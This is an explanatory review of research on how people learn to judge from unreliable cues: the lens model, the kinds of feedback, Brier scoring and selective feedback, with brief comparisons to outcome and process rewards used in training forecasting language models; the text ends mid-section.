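# Which kinds of feedback improve learned judgment under uncertainty

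## Judging from unreliable cues, and the feedback a learner can get

In what psychologists call multiple-cue probability learning, a person practises predicting an uncertain outcome from several pieces of information, or cues, that are each only partly reliable. Doctors do this when they judge how severe a disease is from symptoms and test results, and so do weather forecasters and people who read job applications. Psychologists have run experiments on it since the 1950s, and much of this research is about what information helps a learner improve. Developers of language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, now face a similar question, because they train some of these models to forecast real events and have to choose what to reward.

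### A task with three cues

Durbin (1991), in *Reducing the Effect of Irrelevant Information with Cognitive Feedback*, gave sixty students at the US Naval Postgraduate School a task of this type. Each student screened imaginary job applicants on a computer, which showed three scores from 1 to 9 for each applicant: relevant experience, a general abilities test and an interviewer's rating of management ability. The student then typed in an overall rating, also from 1 to 9, and tried to match a selection committee's rating as closely as possible.

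The three scores are the *cues*. The committee's rating is the *criterion*, meaning the quantity to predict, and the student's rating is the *judgment*. Each applicant is one *trial*. The committee was fictional, and a formula produced its ratings as a weighted sum of the three scores. Students first completed 70 practice trials, in which the committee's rating appeared after each judgment. They then rated three blocks of 26 applicants, and in each block one score did not affect the committee's rating.

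In most experiments of this type, the cues do not fully determine the criterion, so two cases with identical cues can have different correct answers. Even someone using the best possible rule will be wrong on many trials. Castellan (1972), in *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, told his participants in advance that it was "virtually impossible" to be right every time.

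People already have opinions about how to judge job applicants, such as how much an interview should count, so Durbin began with a long practice phase. Other experimenters chose cues that nobody has opinions about. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) summarises a 1965 study by Todd and Hammond in which students looked at cards showing a circle with a chord across it and a pointer on its edge. The students had to estimate a number on the back of each card from the size of the circle and the positions of the chord and pointer.

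Feedback can come after each trial or after a block of trials. In each of 300 trials, Castellan's participants had three seconds to predict which of two arrows would appear, then saw the actual arrow for two seconds. Most groups also got a message every 10 or 20 trials, for example about how much weight each cue deserved. If the weights are calculated from the trials themselves, learners can only get this information after several trials, because nobody can calculate a weight from one case.

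The approach goes back to Egon Brunswik, who worked mainly on perception. A person cannot directly perceive how far away an object is and has to infer it from signs such as the size of the image on the retina, all of them fallible. Brunswik pictured these signs as a lens between the person and the object. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) traces that idea to his colleague Fritz Heider. Smedslund ran the first experiment on learning from multiple cues in 1955. In the same year Kenneth Hammond, a former student of Brunswik's, applied the lens to the judgments of clinical psychologists, and from 1964 he and his students built a large research programme around it (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018, *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*). Holzworth's bibliography lists 315 publications by 1999.

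### The lens model equation

In the lens model the cues stand in the middle. Lines run from them to the criterion on one side and to the judgment on the other, so the diagram treats the task and the person in the same way. Hammond and his colleagues turned the diagram into statistics. Over a set of trials, an analyst fits one regression that predicts the criterion from the cues, and a second that predicts the person's judgments from the same cues. In the notation of Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*:

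$$Y_e = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta_{e,j}X_j + \varepsilon_e, \qquad Y_s = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta_{s,j}X_j + \varepsilon_s$$

The $X_j$ are the cues, $Y_e$ is the criterion and $Y_s$ is the judgment. The weights $\beta_{e,j}$ are the correct ones for the task. The weights $\beta_{s,j}$ are the ones the person in effect uses, whether or not they could state them. The two $\varepsilon$ terms are the parts of the criterion and the judgment that the weighted sums don't account for.

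The lens model equation, in a form that Tucker published in 1964, connects the two regressions to accuracy:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $r_a$ is *achievement*, the correlation between the judgments and the criterion.
- $R_e$ is the predictability of the task, the correlation between the criterion and the best weighted sum of the cues.
- $R_s$ is *consistency*, the correlation between the judgments and the weighted sum that best describes them. It falls when a person treats similar cases differently from one trial to the next.
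- $G$ is *matching*, the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It equals 1 when the learner's weights are proportional to the correct ones.
- $C$ is the correlation between the two error terms. It is above zero when the person gets something right that the weighted sums leave out, such as a curved relation or a cue the analyst did not record.

Many laboratory tasks use a weighted sum, so $C$ is close to zero and achievement is roughly the product of the other three terms. Suppose a student in the screening task has $G = 0.85$, $R_e = R_s = 0.82$ and $C = 0$. Achievement is then 0.85 × 0.82 × 0.82, or about 0.57.

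The student can raise achievement in two ways. Applying the same imperfect weights with perfect consistency would raise $R_s$ to 1 and achievement to 0.70. Finding the correct weights but applying them as inconsistently as before would raise $G$ to 1 and achievement to 0.67. Inconsistency therefore lowers this student's achievement slightly more than the wrong weights do. Doing both would raise achievement to 0.82, which is the maximum because $R_e$ is a property of the task that the student can't change. Even then, the cues account for only 0.82², or about 67%, of the variance in the criterion. A curved relation or another cue might explain some of the rest. The part that no available information could predict is *irreducible randomness*.

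So accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of how much someone has learned. In a study Hammond discussed in 1955, ten clinicians estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and median achievement was only 0.47. But Dhami and Mumpower report that a regression on the same four cues reached 0.479, so the typical clinician could have gained almost nothing by using those cues better. The clinicians improved only when they had more information, reaching a median of 0.64 with the verbal record of the test.

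The equation can also show which components of judgment differ between people. In 1963, Grebstein compared clinicians at three levels of training on a similar task and concluded that performance did not rise with experience. Hammond and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the three groups were alike in consistency and in $C$, but that the more experienced clinicians had higher matching, meaning they knew more about which cues to rely on.

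Hammond's group called $G$ "knowledge" and $R_s$ "cognitive control", and used "consistency" only for agreement between repeated judgments of identical cases. A high $G$ does not guarantee that each weight is right, because quite different weights can give nearly the same predictions when the cues are strongly correlated.

### Four kinds of feedback

An experimenter can tell the learner the answer to a single case, or can describe the task side of the lens, the person's side, or the fit between them. The title of Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues' 1992 paper, *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, lists their names for these three descriptions in order. In the job-screening task, the feedback might read as follows.

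| Kind of feedback | What it describes | Sample message |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | The true value on this trial | "The committee gave this applicant a 6." |
| Task information | How the cues relate to the criterion | "The committee gives half the weight to experience, half to the abilities test and none to the interview." |
| Cognitive information | How the learner has been using the cues | "You have been giving 20% of the weight to experience, 75% to the abilities test and 5% to the interview." |
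| Functional validity information | How closely the judgments match the outcomes overall | "Over the last 26 applicants, your ratings correlated 0.57 with the committee's." |

When a student rates an applicant 8 and then learns that the committee gave a 6, the student's weights may be wrong, the student may have strayed from a good rule in this case, or the applicant may be an exception. Outcome feedback does not show which explanation is right, so the student has to work it out by remembering many earlier cases. Task information gives the student the correct weights directly.

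The student in the table learns from cognitive information that the abilities test has been dominating the ratings, but not whether it should. Castellan makes this point about his own version of such messages. The student can see the error only by comparing his or her own weights with the committee's. Durbin's software let half of the students do this by showing the two as a pair of coloured bars. It could also show the rating a student would have given by following his or her own rule exactly, which is cognitive information about consistency rather than weights.

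Functional validity information measures a learner's overall performance but doesn't by itself show what to change. Castellan's messages about the percentage of correct predictions so far work in much the same way.

Researchers use the older term "cognitive feedback" in two senses. Balzer and colleagues, like most researchers in the tradition that started with Hammond, use it as an umbrella term for task information, cognitive information and functional validity information. Karelaia and Hogarth use it only for information about the judge's own weights, and count task information as a separate category. A claim that cognitive feedback helps people can therefore mean that they improved after seeing the correct weights, or after seeing only their own.

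### Judgments in the form of probabilities

People often have to judge whether an event will happen, and the natural way to express that judgment is as a probability. Achievement is not enough to assess such judgments, because a correlation stays the same if a person states every probability 0.1 too high. Calibration and discrimination also matter. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the events that a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely should happen. *Discrimination* is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The *Brier score* is sensitive to both. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better.

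Suppose a firm hires ten applicants, and five are still there a year later. Ann, Ben and Cara each gave every applicant a probability of staying.

| | Forecasts | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5 for all ten | Perfect | None | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0.8 for five, of whom four stayed; 0.2 for the other five, of whom one stayed | Perfect | Good | 0.16 |
| Cara | 1 where Ben said 0.8; 0 where he said 0.2 | Poor | As good as Ben's | 0.20 |

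Ben missed by 0.2 eight times and by 0.8 twice, so his average squared error was (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Cara sorted the applicants exactly as he did and scored worse only because she was overconfident. Ann was never overconfident, but her forecasts did not distinguish between applicants.

A little algebra shows why the score works. If an event has a true chance $p$ and the forecaster says $q$, the expected Brier score is

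$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The second term is the randomness that remains even for a forecaster who knows $p$. If the true chances were 0.8 and 0.2, it would equal 0.16, which is Ben's score. The first term is the penalty for stating a probability other than $p$, which is 0.04 for Cara and 0.09 for Ann. Because a forecaster does best on average by reporting $p$, statisticians call the Brier score a strictly proper scoring rule. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of the usual measures for language models that forecast events.

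### Training a language model by reward

A language model generates text piece by piece, with a probability for each possible next piece. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, changes those probabilities. The model answers a question, a scoring rule assigns the answer a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model so that answers with higher rewards become more likely. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) formally defines the goal as maximizing the expected reward over the responses the model generates. For forecasting, the reward can be the Brier score with its sign reversed. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), the model outputs a probability $\hat p$ for a future event, and the reward is $-(\hat p - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 therefore receives a reward of −0.04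 if the event happens and −0.64 if it does not. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses the same score for a model that can use tools and that forecasts on successive dates, and adds a reward for correctly formatted answers and valid tool calls.

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer and what turned out to be true, so a forecaster trained only on outcomes gets the same reward for a probability of 0.8 whether it reasoned carefully or carelessly. A *process reward* depends on the reasoning or actions that led to the answer. For a question $x$ and a response $y$ of $n$ pieces, *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) defines an outcome reward as a function $r(x, y)$ of the complete response and a process reward as a function $r(x, y_{1:k})$ of the first $k$ pieces. A process reward can score a step in an argument, a tool call or a turn in a dialogue (*Enhancing Large Language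 Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, 2025). The scores often come from a second trained model, called a *process reward model*. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents such models as a way to give more detailed feedback than a single score for a long chain of reasoning.

Outcome reward closely resembles outcome feedback, since in both the learner commits to a judgment, the event happens or does not, and the signal depends on the distance between the two. By Dhami and Mumpower's account of the experiments, people learn slowly and with difficulty from that signal alone, and do better with information about the task. It is unclear whether these findings tell us anything about how to train models. If people struggle because a single chance outcome carries little information, models should struggle too. If people struggle because of limited memory, or because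 they drop a good rule after one bad miss, a training program that draws on thousands of cases may not have the same problem. Process reward also isn't equivalent to task information, because a score for a reasoning step does not state how much weight a cue deserves.

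## How much a single outcome can teach

If people learn slowly from outcomes, either the outcomes contain too little information or people make poor use of it. One way to find out is to calculate what an ideal statistical learner, with perfect memory and arithmetic, could learn from the same trials.

### Numerical outcomes

When the outcome is a number, such as the selection committee's rating, the ideal learner can run the same regression of criterion on cues as the analyst does in the lens model. The regression gives an estimated weight for each cue. Its standard error measures how far the estimate is likely to be from the correct weight, and about 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors. If the cues and the criterion are on a standardised scale, the standard error for cue $j$ is

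$$SE(\hat\beta_j) = \sqrt{\frac{1-R^2}{(n-k-1)(1-R_j^2)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of trials and $k$ the number of cues. $R^2$ is the share of the variance in the criterion that the cues account for, which is the square of $R_e$. $R_j^2$ is the share of the variance in cue $j$ that the other cues account for, so it is zero when the cues are uncorrelated.

A task with three cues, an $R_e$ of 0.8 and 100 trials is fairly ordinary. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average $R_e$ of 0.79 across 259 tasks, and an average of 88 judgments per person, excluding the earlier blocks of learning experiments. If the cues are uncorrelated, the standard error of each estimated weight is √(0.36/96), or about 0.06. If they are also equally important, each correct weight is 0.46, so the learner can easily tell any of them from a worthless cue.

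Correlated cues are harder to separate. If every pair of cues correlates 0.8, the other two account for 71% of the variance in each cue, and the standard error rises to about 0.11. Equal weights would be 0.29 each, and an estimate could easily fall anywhere from 0.06 to 0.51. The learner would have only a vague idea of which cue mattered most, but it would still predict well because correlated cues can largely substitute for each other. In both versions of the task, matching would average about 0.96 after 20 trials and about 0.99 after 100.

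So a hundred numerical outcomes are enough for regression to estimate the weights, and when people still have the wrong weights after that many trials, as they often do, a shortage of information isn't the cause. The comparison is a little unfair to people, because the regression is correctly set up in advance as a weighted sum of these three cues with constant weights. A learner who also had to consider curved relations or dozens of possible cues would need more trials.

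### Yes/no outcomes

An outcome that only shows whether an event happened carries much less information. Suppose an employer knows that 60% of hires succeed, and wonders whether the figure is 70% for people who have done an internship. The employer wants no more than a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. By the standard formula for a two-sided test, that takes about 180 hires who have done an internship. If the employer must estimate both rates, it takes about 360 hires of each kind. Even when the 60% rate is known, telling it from 65% takes about 740 hires, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

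An employer who thinks the true success rate is equally likely to be 60% or 70% should raise their confidence in the higher figure from 50% to 54% after one success, or lower it to 43% after one failure. A single bad hire should therefore barely change anyone's mind. The same arithmetic applies when developers reward a language model based on the outcomes of yes/no events.

### Dividing one result among several cues

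When a hire fails, the employer has to decide which of the cues, if any, was misleading. Researchers call this problem *credit assignment*. It also arises when a result depends on a series of steps. A doctor who takes a history, orders a test and chooses a treatment may learn only whether the patient recovered. Similarly, a language model may write fifty steps of reasoning and receive only one reward, based on the outcome.

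Regression solves the problem for cues by using many cases in which the cues vary separately, but it needs a record of all of them. The *delta rule* is a simpler method that keeps only the current weights and adjusts them after each outcome:

$$\Delta w_j = \alpha\,(y - \hat y)\,x_j$$

Here $\hat y$ is the prediction, $y$ is the outcome, $x_j$ is the value of cue $j$, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which scales the adjustments. If the outcome is higher than the prediction, the weights of cues with positive values go up and the weights of cues with negative values go down. The weights of cues with values furthest from zero change the most.

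Suppose a learner applies the rule to the job-screening task, with a learning rate of 0.1. The committee gives half the weight to experience, half to the abilities test and none to the interview. Scores and ratings are measured as distances from the average of 5. The learner's three weights start at zero, so the learner predicts a 5 for the first applicant.

| Trial | Scores (experience, test, interview) | Predicted rating | Committee's rating | New weights |
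|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 5, 7 | 5.0 | 6 | 0.20, 0.00, 0.20 |
| 2 | 6, 4, 8 | 5.8 | 5 | 0.12, 0.08, −0.04 |
| 3 | 7, 7, 5 | 5.4 | 7 | 0.44, 0.40, −0.04 |

After the first trial, the interview and experience get equal credit, because both scores were high and that one case couldn't show which one mattered. The second applicant did very well in the interview but got only an average rating, so the interview loses its credit. Experience also loses some, though it shouldn't. By the end of the third trial, the weights are close to the correct ones.

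That is partly because this committee followed its formula exactly. If it had made an exception and given the third applicant a 4, the weights would have been −0.16, −0.20 and −0.04, and the learner would be marking people down for experience. A lower learning rate limits the effect of one odd case, but it also slows learning from normal ones. With a low enough rate and enough trials, the weights settle close to those a regression would produce. Developers train neural networks with a more elaborate version of the same procedure.

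Some evidence suggests that people learn in a similar way. In an experiment by Geana (2014), people had to learn which features of the stimuli were valuable. Geana used different models of learning to estimate each participant's current beliefs, then chose stimuli meant to make learning easier or harder for that participant. The stimuli had the intended effect when the estimates came from a reinforcement-learning model, but not when they came from a model of an ideal Bayesian observer. Geana describes the way people learned as clearly suboptimal but easier to compute.

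People can also guess a rule, keep it while it seems to work and then try another. *Learning what is relevant for rewards via value-based serial hypothesis testing* describes an experiment in which participants built objects by choosing a feature on each of three dimensions, and received rewards that depended partly on chance. When they knew that few dimensions mattered, they tended to test one rule at a time, but they relied more on gradually adjusting the value of each feature when more dimensions mattered.

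### Delayed and missing outcomes

All of these calculations assume that the learner sees the outcome of every case, and soon. An employer may wait a year or more to find out how good a new employee is, and by then may not remember the interview. Delay only slows down an ideal learner with written records, but in people it may harm some parts of learning more than others. In experiments by Crossley, delayed feedback interfered with learning where to set a cut-off, but not with discovering which feature of the stimulus was relevant.

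Learners never see many outcomes, often because of their own decisions. Einhorn and Hogarth (1978), in *Confidence in judgment*, tried to explain why people are so confident in judgments that research shows to be poor. An employer sees how well the people they hired turn out, but not how well the rejected applicants would have done. Suppose that 70% of all applicants would succeed in the job. The employer gives 200 applicants a test that doesn't predict success, and hires the 100 who pass. About 70 of the 100 hires succeed, so the employer seems good at choosing people. About 70 of the rejected applicants would have succeeded too, but the employer never finds that out.

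A low success rate among hires can also make a good test look bad. If only 10% of applicants would succeed and the test doubles that rate among those who pass, 80% of the people hired for passing will still fail. To judge the test, the employer needs to compare the success rates of people who passed and people who didn't.

Hiring someone can also change the outcome. A new employee may do well because of good training, and the employer may take this as further proof of good selection. In *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), a later review, Einhorn and Hogarth report that their formal model combined such effects with the base rate, the share of applicants accepted, and the true validity of the judgment. In the model, people could become and remain overconfident in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions.

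Even an ideal learner can't tell from this one-sided evidence how well the test predicts performance if the test is pass/fail and the employer hires only people who pass, however many hires there are. If the test gives a score, the learner can check whether hires with very high scores do better than hires who only just passed. That comparison is weaker than one across all applicants. With normally distributed scores, a test that correlates 0.5 with performance among all applicants correlates only about 0.33 among the top half. The learner would need nearly three times as many cases to estimate the slope as well as it could from all applicants, and would have to assume that the same relation holds for applicants who scored too low to be hired.

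Sometimes a school does learn how the applicants it rejected would have done. *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* describes how the Texas legislature suddenly required the University of Texas medical school in Houston to admit 50 more applicants in 1979. The school had already rejected them, largely because of interviews, but they did about as well as the students it had chosen first. Without the new law, the school would have seen only that its original choices did well.

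### How people fill the gaps

Selective feedback doesn't always harm learning. In *Constructivist Coding*, Elwin, Juslin, Olsson and Enkvist (2007) found that people who had learned from selective and biased feedback performed no worse than others. They concluded that people reconstruct experience from what they know about the task, rather than simply recording the outcomes they see. Someone who rejects an applicant and hears nothing more may remember correctly rejecting an unsuitable applicant. *Why don't they learn*, an article about managers who stick to poor selection methods, suggests that managers probably assume the people they turn down were unsuitable.

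An earlier experiment showed that people can treat answers they worked out themselves much like real experience. Olsson and Juslin (2002), in *Experience and Pseudo-Experience*, divided 40 students into pairs of a "teacher" and a "student". Both used four features, such as leg length, to judge how poisonous imaginary bugs were. Only the teachers saw the correct answers, and after every 55 trials they sent their students written advice. The experimenters then tested everyone on both familiar and new bugs. The students were more accurate on the familiar bugs, even when the advice had contained only rules and no examples. If they had only applied a rule, they should have been equally accurate on both, so they seem to have stored their own answers in memory and used them as if someone had confirmed them.

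Filling gaps in this way works well if the original belief is roughly right, but if it is wrong, the person accumulates false evidence for it. *Living and Learning* (2012), a follow-up by Elwin, reports two experiments in which participants recruited job applicants and started with incorrect beliefs. When the goal was to perform well, participants hired fewer people and kept their incorrect beliefs. When the goal was to learn, they hired more, saw a more representative sample and corrected their beliefs. Participants who hired few people also came to believe that few applicants were suitable.

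People can neglect missing cases even when they have enough information to allow for them. *What you see* compares two groups who received equivalent information, but only one group saw every signal on the screen. The other group's beliefs leaned towards the signals they saw, and some feedback did not remove the bias. The employer with the pass/fail test, by contrast, doesn't have the information needed to allow for missing cases.

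### Kind and wicked environments

Lewis Thomas, a medical author, told the story of an early twentieth-century New York doctor who was famous for diagnosing typhoid fever before anyone else could see it. The doctor examined patients by feeling their tongues, and they soon developed typhoid because he was spreading it with his hands. He had plenty of outcome feedback, and it confirmed every prediction, but he learned the wrong lesson from it.

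*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) uses this as an example of a *wicked* environment, where outcomes are misleading, poor or missing. In a *kind* environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful and links outcomes to the right judgments. The difference depends on how well the situation in which people learn matches the one in which they use what they learned. An environment can be kind even if outcomes are partly random, as when a test predicts job performance imperfectly but in the same way for past and future applicants.

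The outcomes a learner sees can be misleading. An employer who scores applicants may never see how low scorers would have performed, and the people it hires may do well because they get excellent mentors. The applicant pool may also change without the employer noticing, for example if a local university lowers its admission standards. Learners may also stop collecting evidence too early. A manager who tries a new process once, gets a bad result and never tries it again won't find out whether the result was a fluke. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect.

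A noisy but kind environment can be harder to predict in than a mildly wicked one, but random errors tend to average out over more cases, as the standard error formula describes. Hogarth and colleagues point out that a larger sample may not help when the mismatch is systematic. It could just make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

Knowing about the mismatch doesn't always make it easy to fix. *Behavioral Decision Theory* gives the example of a busy waiter who believes he can spot generous tippers and gives them better service. If better service leads to bigger tips, his predictions will come true whether or not he can spot generous people. To find out whether he can, he would have to give poor service to some customers he expects to tip well and good service to some of the others, and he would lose money if his guesses were right.

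## What people learn from outcomes alone

Regression can estimate the weights of three cues from only about a hundred numerical outcomes. In most of the experiments below, people had similar evidence in a kind environment, where they saw the true outcome of each case immediately and the rule behind it usually stayed the same. Some experimenters still found that people learned almost nothing, while others found that they performed almost as well as possible.

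### Experiments in which people learned little

Hoffman, Earle and Slovic reported one of the worst results in 1981. Klayman (1983), in *Learning in a Probabilistic Environment*, describes their task, in which participants predicted a number from three cues. The rule was

$$Y = 0.8\sin x_1 + 0.4\sin x_2 + 0.2\sin x_3 + e$$

where $e$ was random and accounted for 12% of the variance. Someone who knew the rule could have achieved a correlation of 0.94 with the outcomes. After 200 trials, the average participant had reached 0.21. It made no difference whether participants could experiment with the cues or only observe them.

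In 1973, Hammond, Summers and Deane used the same kind of rule and gave 30 students outcome feedback, task information or both. According to Holzworth's summary, students didn't need outcome feedback to improve, and it made their performance worse. The harm was to students who could have relied on task information instead. Every student received some kind of feedback, so the experiment can't show whether people with no other information would do better without outcomes.

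In 1980 the psychologist Berndt Brehmer reviewed this research, including many of his own experiments, under the title "In one word: Not from experience". He concluded that people do not learn optimal strategies from experience, even after "massive amounts of practice", because they lack adequate ways of thinking about chance. However, people can learn a lot without reaching optimal performance.

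### Experiments in which people learned well

In 1965, Peterson, Hammond and Summers gave 57 people a task with three cues and 200 trials. The best weighted sum of the cues correlated 0.83 with the criterion, and participants' judgments correlated about 0.73 with it. The correct weights were 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, while their weights averaged about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21. Participants relied too little on the best cue and slightly too much on the worst, but they ranked the cues correctly, and the three weights were clearly distinct after 40 trials.

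The same researchers also tested whether people notice when a rule changes. They had 29 nurses make predictions from three cues with weights of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, with outcomes as the only feedback. The nurses ranked the cues correctly within the first 20 trials. After 100 trials the researchers reversed the weights, and the nurses got the new order right in the third block of 20 trials.

Klayman writes that people seem "absolutely terrible" at learning from uncertain outcomes, except when the relations are linear. He cites a 1978 experiment by Brehmer and a colleague in which the criterion rose in proportion to each of two cues. The highest attainable correlation was 0.80, and participants passed 0.70 after 60 trials.

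People can also understand what they have learned. *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning* (Lagnado, Newell and colleagues, 2006) reports three experiments in which people learned to predict an outcome from four cues. Using new measures, the researchers found that participants had accurate knowledge of how the task worked and how they were making their judgments. Earlier researchers had claimed that people could become good at such tasks without knowing either. By contrast, in a 1973 experiment by Brehmer and Qvarnström, 60 students doing an imaginary medical task could report how much weight they gave each cue but could not work out the best weights from experience.

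Klayman suspected that the usual laboratory task makes people look worse than they are. It rewards them for finding "the rule", gives them only a few hours, and tells them what the cues are, whereas in ordinary life much of the work is finding out what to look at. In his experiment, 12 students predicted where a moving point would stop on a screen of geometric figures. The answer was a weighted sum of six cues. The screen showed two of them directly, the size and shape of a figure, but the students had to discover the other four, such as how close the point's path came to the figure.

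Over seven days and about ten hours, the students improved gradually, at least until the sixth day. Six of them wrote hints for an imaginary newcomer. Over time, these hints included more of the correct cues, but they rarely mentioned how much each cue mattered. However, this task had no random element, and the students did most of their learning in half-hour sessions where they could set up their own tests. This gave them much more information than someone gets from judging one case after another and hearing the outcomes.

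### Which tasks people can learn

Hoffman's and Peterson's participants had the same number of cues and trials, but chance accounted for 12% of the variance in Hoffman's task and about 31% in Peterson's. The most obvious difference between the tasks is the shape of the relations between the cues and the criterion. With a sine curve, raising a cue can raise the criterion in one part of the cue's range and lower it in another.

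Klayman (1988), in *When Half Right is not Half Bad*, suggests why relations that change direction are so difficult to learn from outcomes alone. The simplest way to remember an outcome is to note that more of one thing went with more, or less, of another. That is enough to discover a straight-line relation, but if the direction keeps changing, a learner who remembers outcomes this way may conclude that there is no relation.

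People can learn some curves with enough practice. In a 1969 experiment by Summers, Summers and Karkau, students estimated the age of simulated blood cells from two features. Their early estimates tended to follow a straight line, but after 640 trials most students' estimates matched the rule relating the features to age, whether it was linear, multiplicative or exponential. An exponential curve never changes direction, which may have made it easier to learn.

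Learning also depends on whether the relation between cue and outcome is positive or negative. Naylor and Clark (1968) gave 90 students 200 trials with a single cue, whose correlation with the outcome ranged from −0.80 to +0.80 across groups. Students' judgments followed the cue more closely than the outcome did when the relation was positive, and less closely when it was negative. Brehmer (1973) found that people also learned positive relations faster.

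As outcomes become more random, achievement necessarily falls, and people also make poorer use of the information that remains. Uhl (1966) trained people for 360 trials on three cues that together accounted for 100%, 67%, 33% or none of the variance in the criterion. Participants' judgments depended less on the cues as the outcome became more random.

Extra cues can make learning harder, even when they are useful. In a 1966 experiment by Dudycha and Naylor, adding a second cue to a weak one improved performance, but adding it to a strong one made performance worse. Castellan tested irrelevant cues on 595 students in 1973 and found that the harm they did shrank over 400 trials but did not disappear. *How people learn about causal influence when there are many possible causes* (2018) points out that even if many cues together predict an outcome well, each one may be only weakly related to it.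 If the cues are uncorrelated and equally important and $R_e$ is 0.8, each cue correlates 0.57 with the outcome when there are two cues, but only 0.25 when there are ten.

A learner who already knows roughly what to look for can overcome some of these difficulties. In a 1981 experiment by Camerer, which Klayman describes, business students made predictions about a commodities market in which the effect of a price change depended on the volume of trade. Students learned this relationship from outcomes when the cues had meaningful names, but not when the cues were unnamed or when students had the names without feedback. The names therefore helped students make sense of the outcomes, but did not give away the answer on their own.

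People's expectations about named cues can mislead them, but even a misleading idea of how the cues are related may be better than none. Sniezek found in 1986 that people learned relations between named cues better than relations between abstract cues, even when the data seemed odd. Some participants invented complicated theories about the weather to explain why temperatures rose with distance north of the equator.

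### Looking for a rule without exceptions

Brehmer argues that people learn poorly because they look for a rule that always works. When a good rule produces a miss, they take this as proof that it is wrong and try another. A rule that is right 80% of the time has a 33% chance of getting through five trials without a miss, and an 11% chance of getting through ten. Someone who drops a rule at the first miss will therefore soon drop the best one available. Klayman reports that participants in these experiments do reject correct ideas, and often return to ideas they had already rejected.

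People also look for patterns in simple guessing experiments. If one of two events happens at random 70% of the time, the best strategy is to predict it every time, which is correct on 70% of trials. Many people instead predict it on about 70% of trials and are correct on only 58%. Peterson and Ulehla suspected that they were looking for a pattern in the sequence. In 1965 they had 21 participants produce the events themselves by throwing a die, which gave them little reason to expect a pattern. These participants predicted the likelier event more often than 21 others who saw a sequence prepared in advance.

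Earle tested in 1973 whether careful reasoning helps. He asked half of his participants to answer quickly from their first impressions and the other half to reason slowly with pencil and paper. The slow reasoners did better when a rule predicted the criterion perfectly, but the quick ones did better when the best attainable correlation was 0.95. This fits Brehmer's explanation, because someone who analyses every discrepancy will waste effort on the random ones.

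In four single-cue experiments reported in *Task information and performance in probabilistic inference tasks* (Brehmer and Kuylenstierna, 1978), telling people that the task was probabilistic did not make them adopt a better strategy. Paying people for accuracy can even make them perform worse. *Learning From Feedback* (Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues, 1991) describes an experiment in which Arkes, Dawes and Christensen gave participants a rule that would be right 70% of the time. Participants who could earn money for good performance were more willing to abandon the rule, and they did worse than those who could not.

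There are two reasons not to rely entirely on this explanation. First, people also make the opposite mistake of interpreting ambiguous results in favour of what they already believe and blaming chance for results that don't fit. Klayman thinks they change their minds too readily when they expect too much of a good rule, especially if they know little about what produces the outcomes. Second, some apparent rule-switching may be gradual learning. Lagnado and colleagues used a series of regressions to follow how each person's weights changed over the trials, and concluded that people can seem to use poor strategies when they are gradually adjusting to the outcomes they have seen, much as a learner does under the delta rule.

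### Knowing a rule and applying it

Hammond and Summers argued in 1972 that knowledge (matching) and cognitive control (consistency) are separate skills. They reviewed experiments on cue learning, clinical judgment and conflicts between people, and concluded that poor performance often comes from a lack of control.

Peterson's 57 participants had a consistency of about 0.90, and their judgments correlated about 0.85 with the predictions of the best weighted sum. This correlation equals matching times consistency, so their matching was about 0.94. Perfect consistency with the same weights would have raised their achievement by about 11%, while perfect weights with the same consistency would have raised it by only about 6%. Even so, regression would have found the weights slightly better after only 20 trials of a similar task.

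In a 1969 experiment by Schenck, people had two equally useful cues and gave them almost exactly the right weights. So their accuracy depended almost entirely on how predictable the task was and how consistently they applied those weights.

Outcome feedback can make people less consistent. If someone has the right weights and changes them after every miss, they are responding to chance. Brehmer and Lindberg (1971) found that people who had learned to use a single cue followed it more closely once feedback stopped. Connolly and Miklausich (1973) added errors to the feedback, so that the "right answer" was sometimes wrong. Performance fell as the errors grew, mainly because people became less consistent in applying their knowledge rather than because they lost it. The same process could explain why outcome feedback did harm in Hammond, Summers and Deane's experiment, where some students also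 had information about the task.

But low consistency does not prove that someone knows a good rule and fails to apply it. Hogarth and colleagues point out that a person's judgments can vary because of poor attention or deliberate experiments with different strategies. Someone who keeps switching rules, as Brehmer described, will also have low consistency. In tasks with curved relations like Hoffman's, lack of knowledge seems to be a large part of the problem, because people can use such relations once an experimenter describes them.

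### Predictable and unpredictable exceptions

If people give up good rules because of misses, it should matter which cases they miss. Ashby and Vucovich (2016), in *The Role of Feedback Contingency in Perceptual Category Learning*, tested this with discs that belonged to category A or B and had stripes of varying width and angle. For some participants, the best rule used only the width, and for others it combined width and angle. In every group, the best rule was right 80% of the time.

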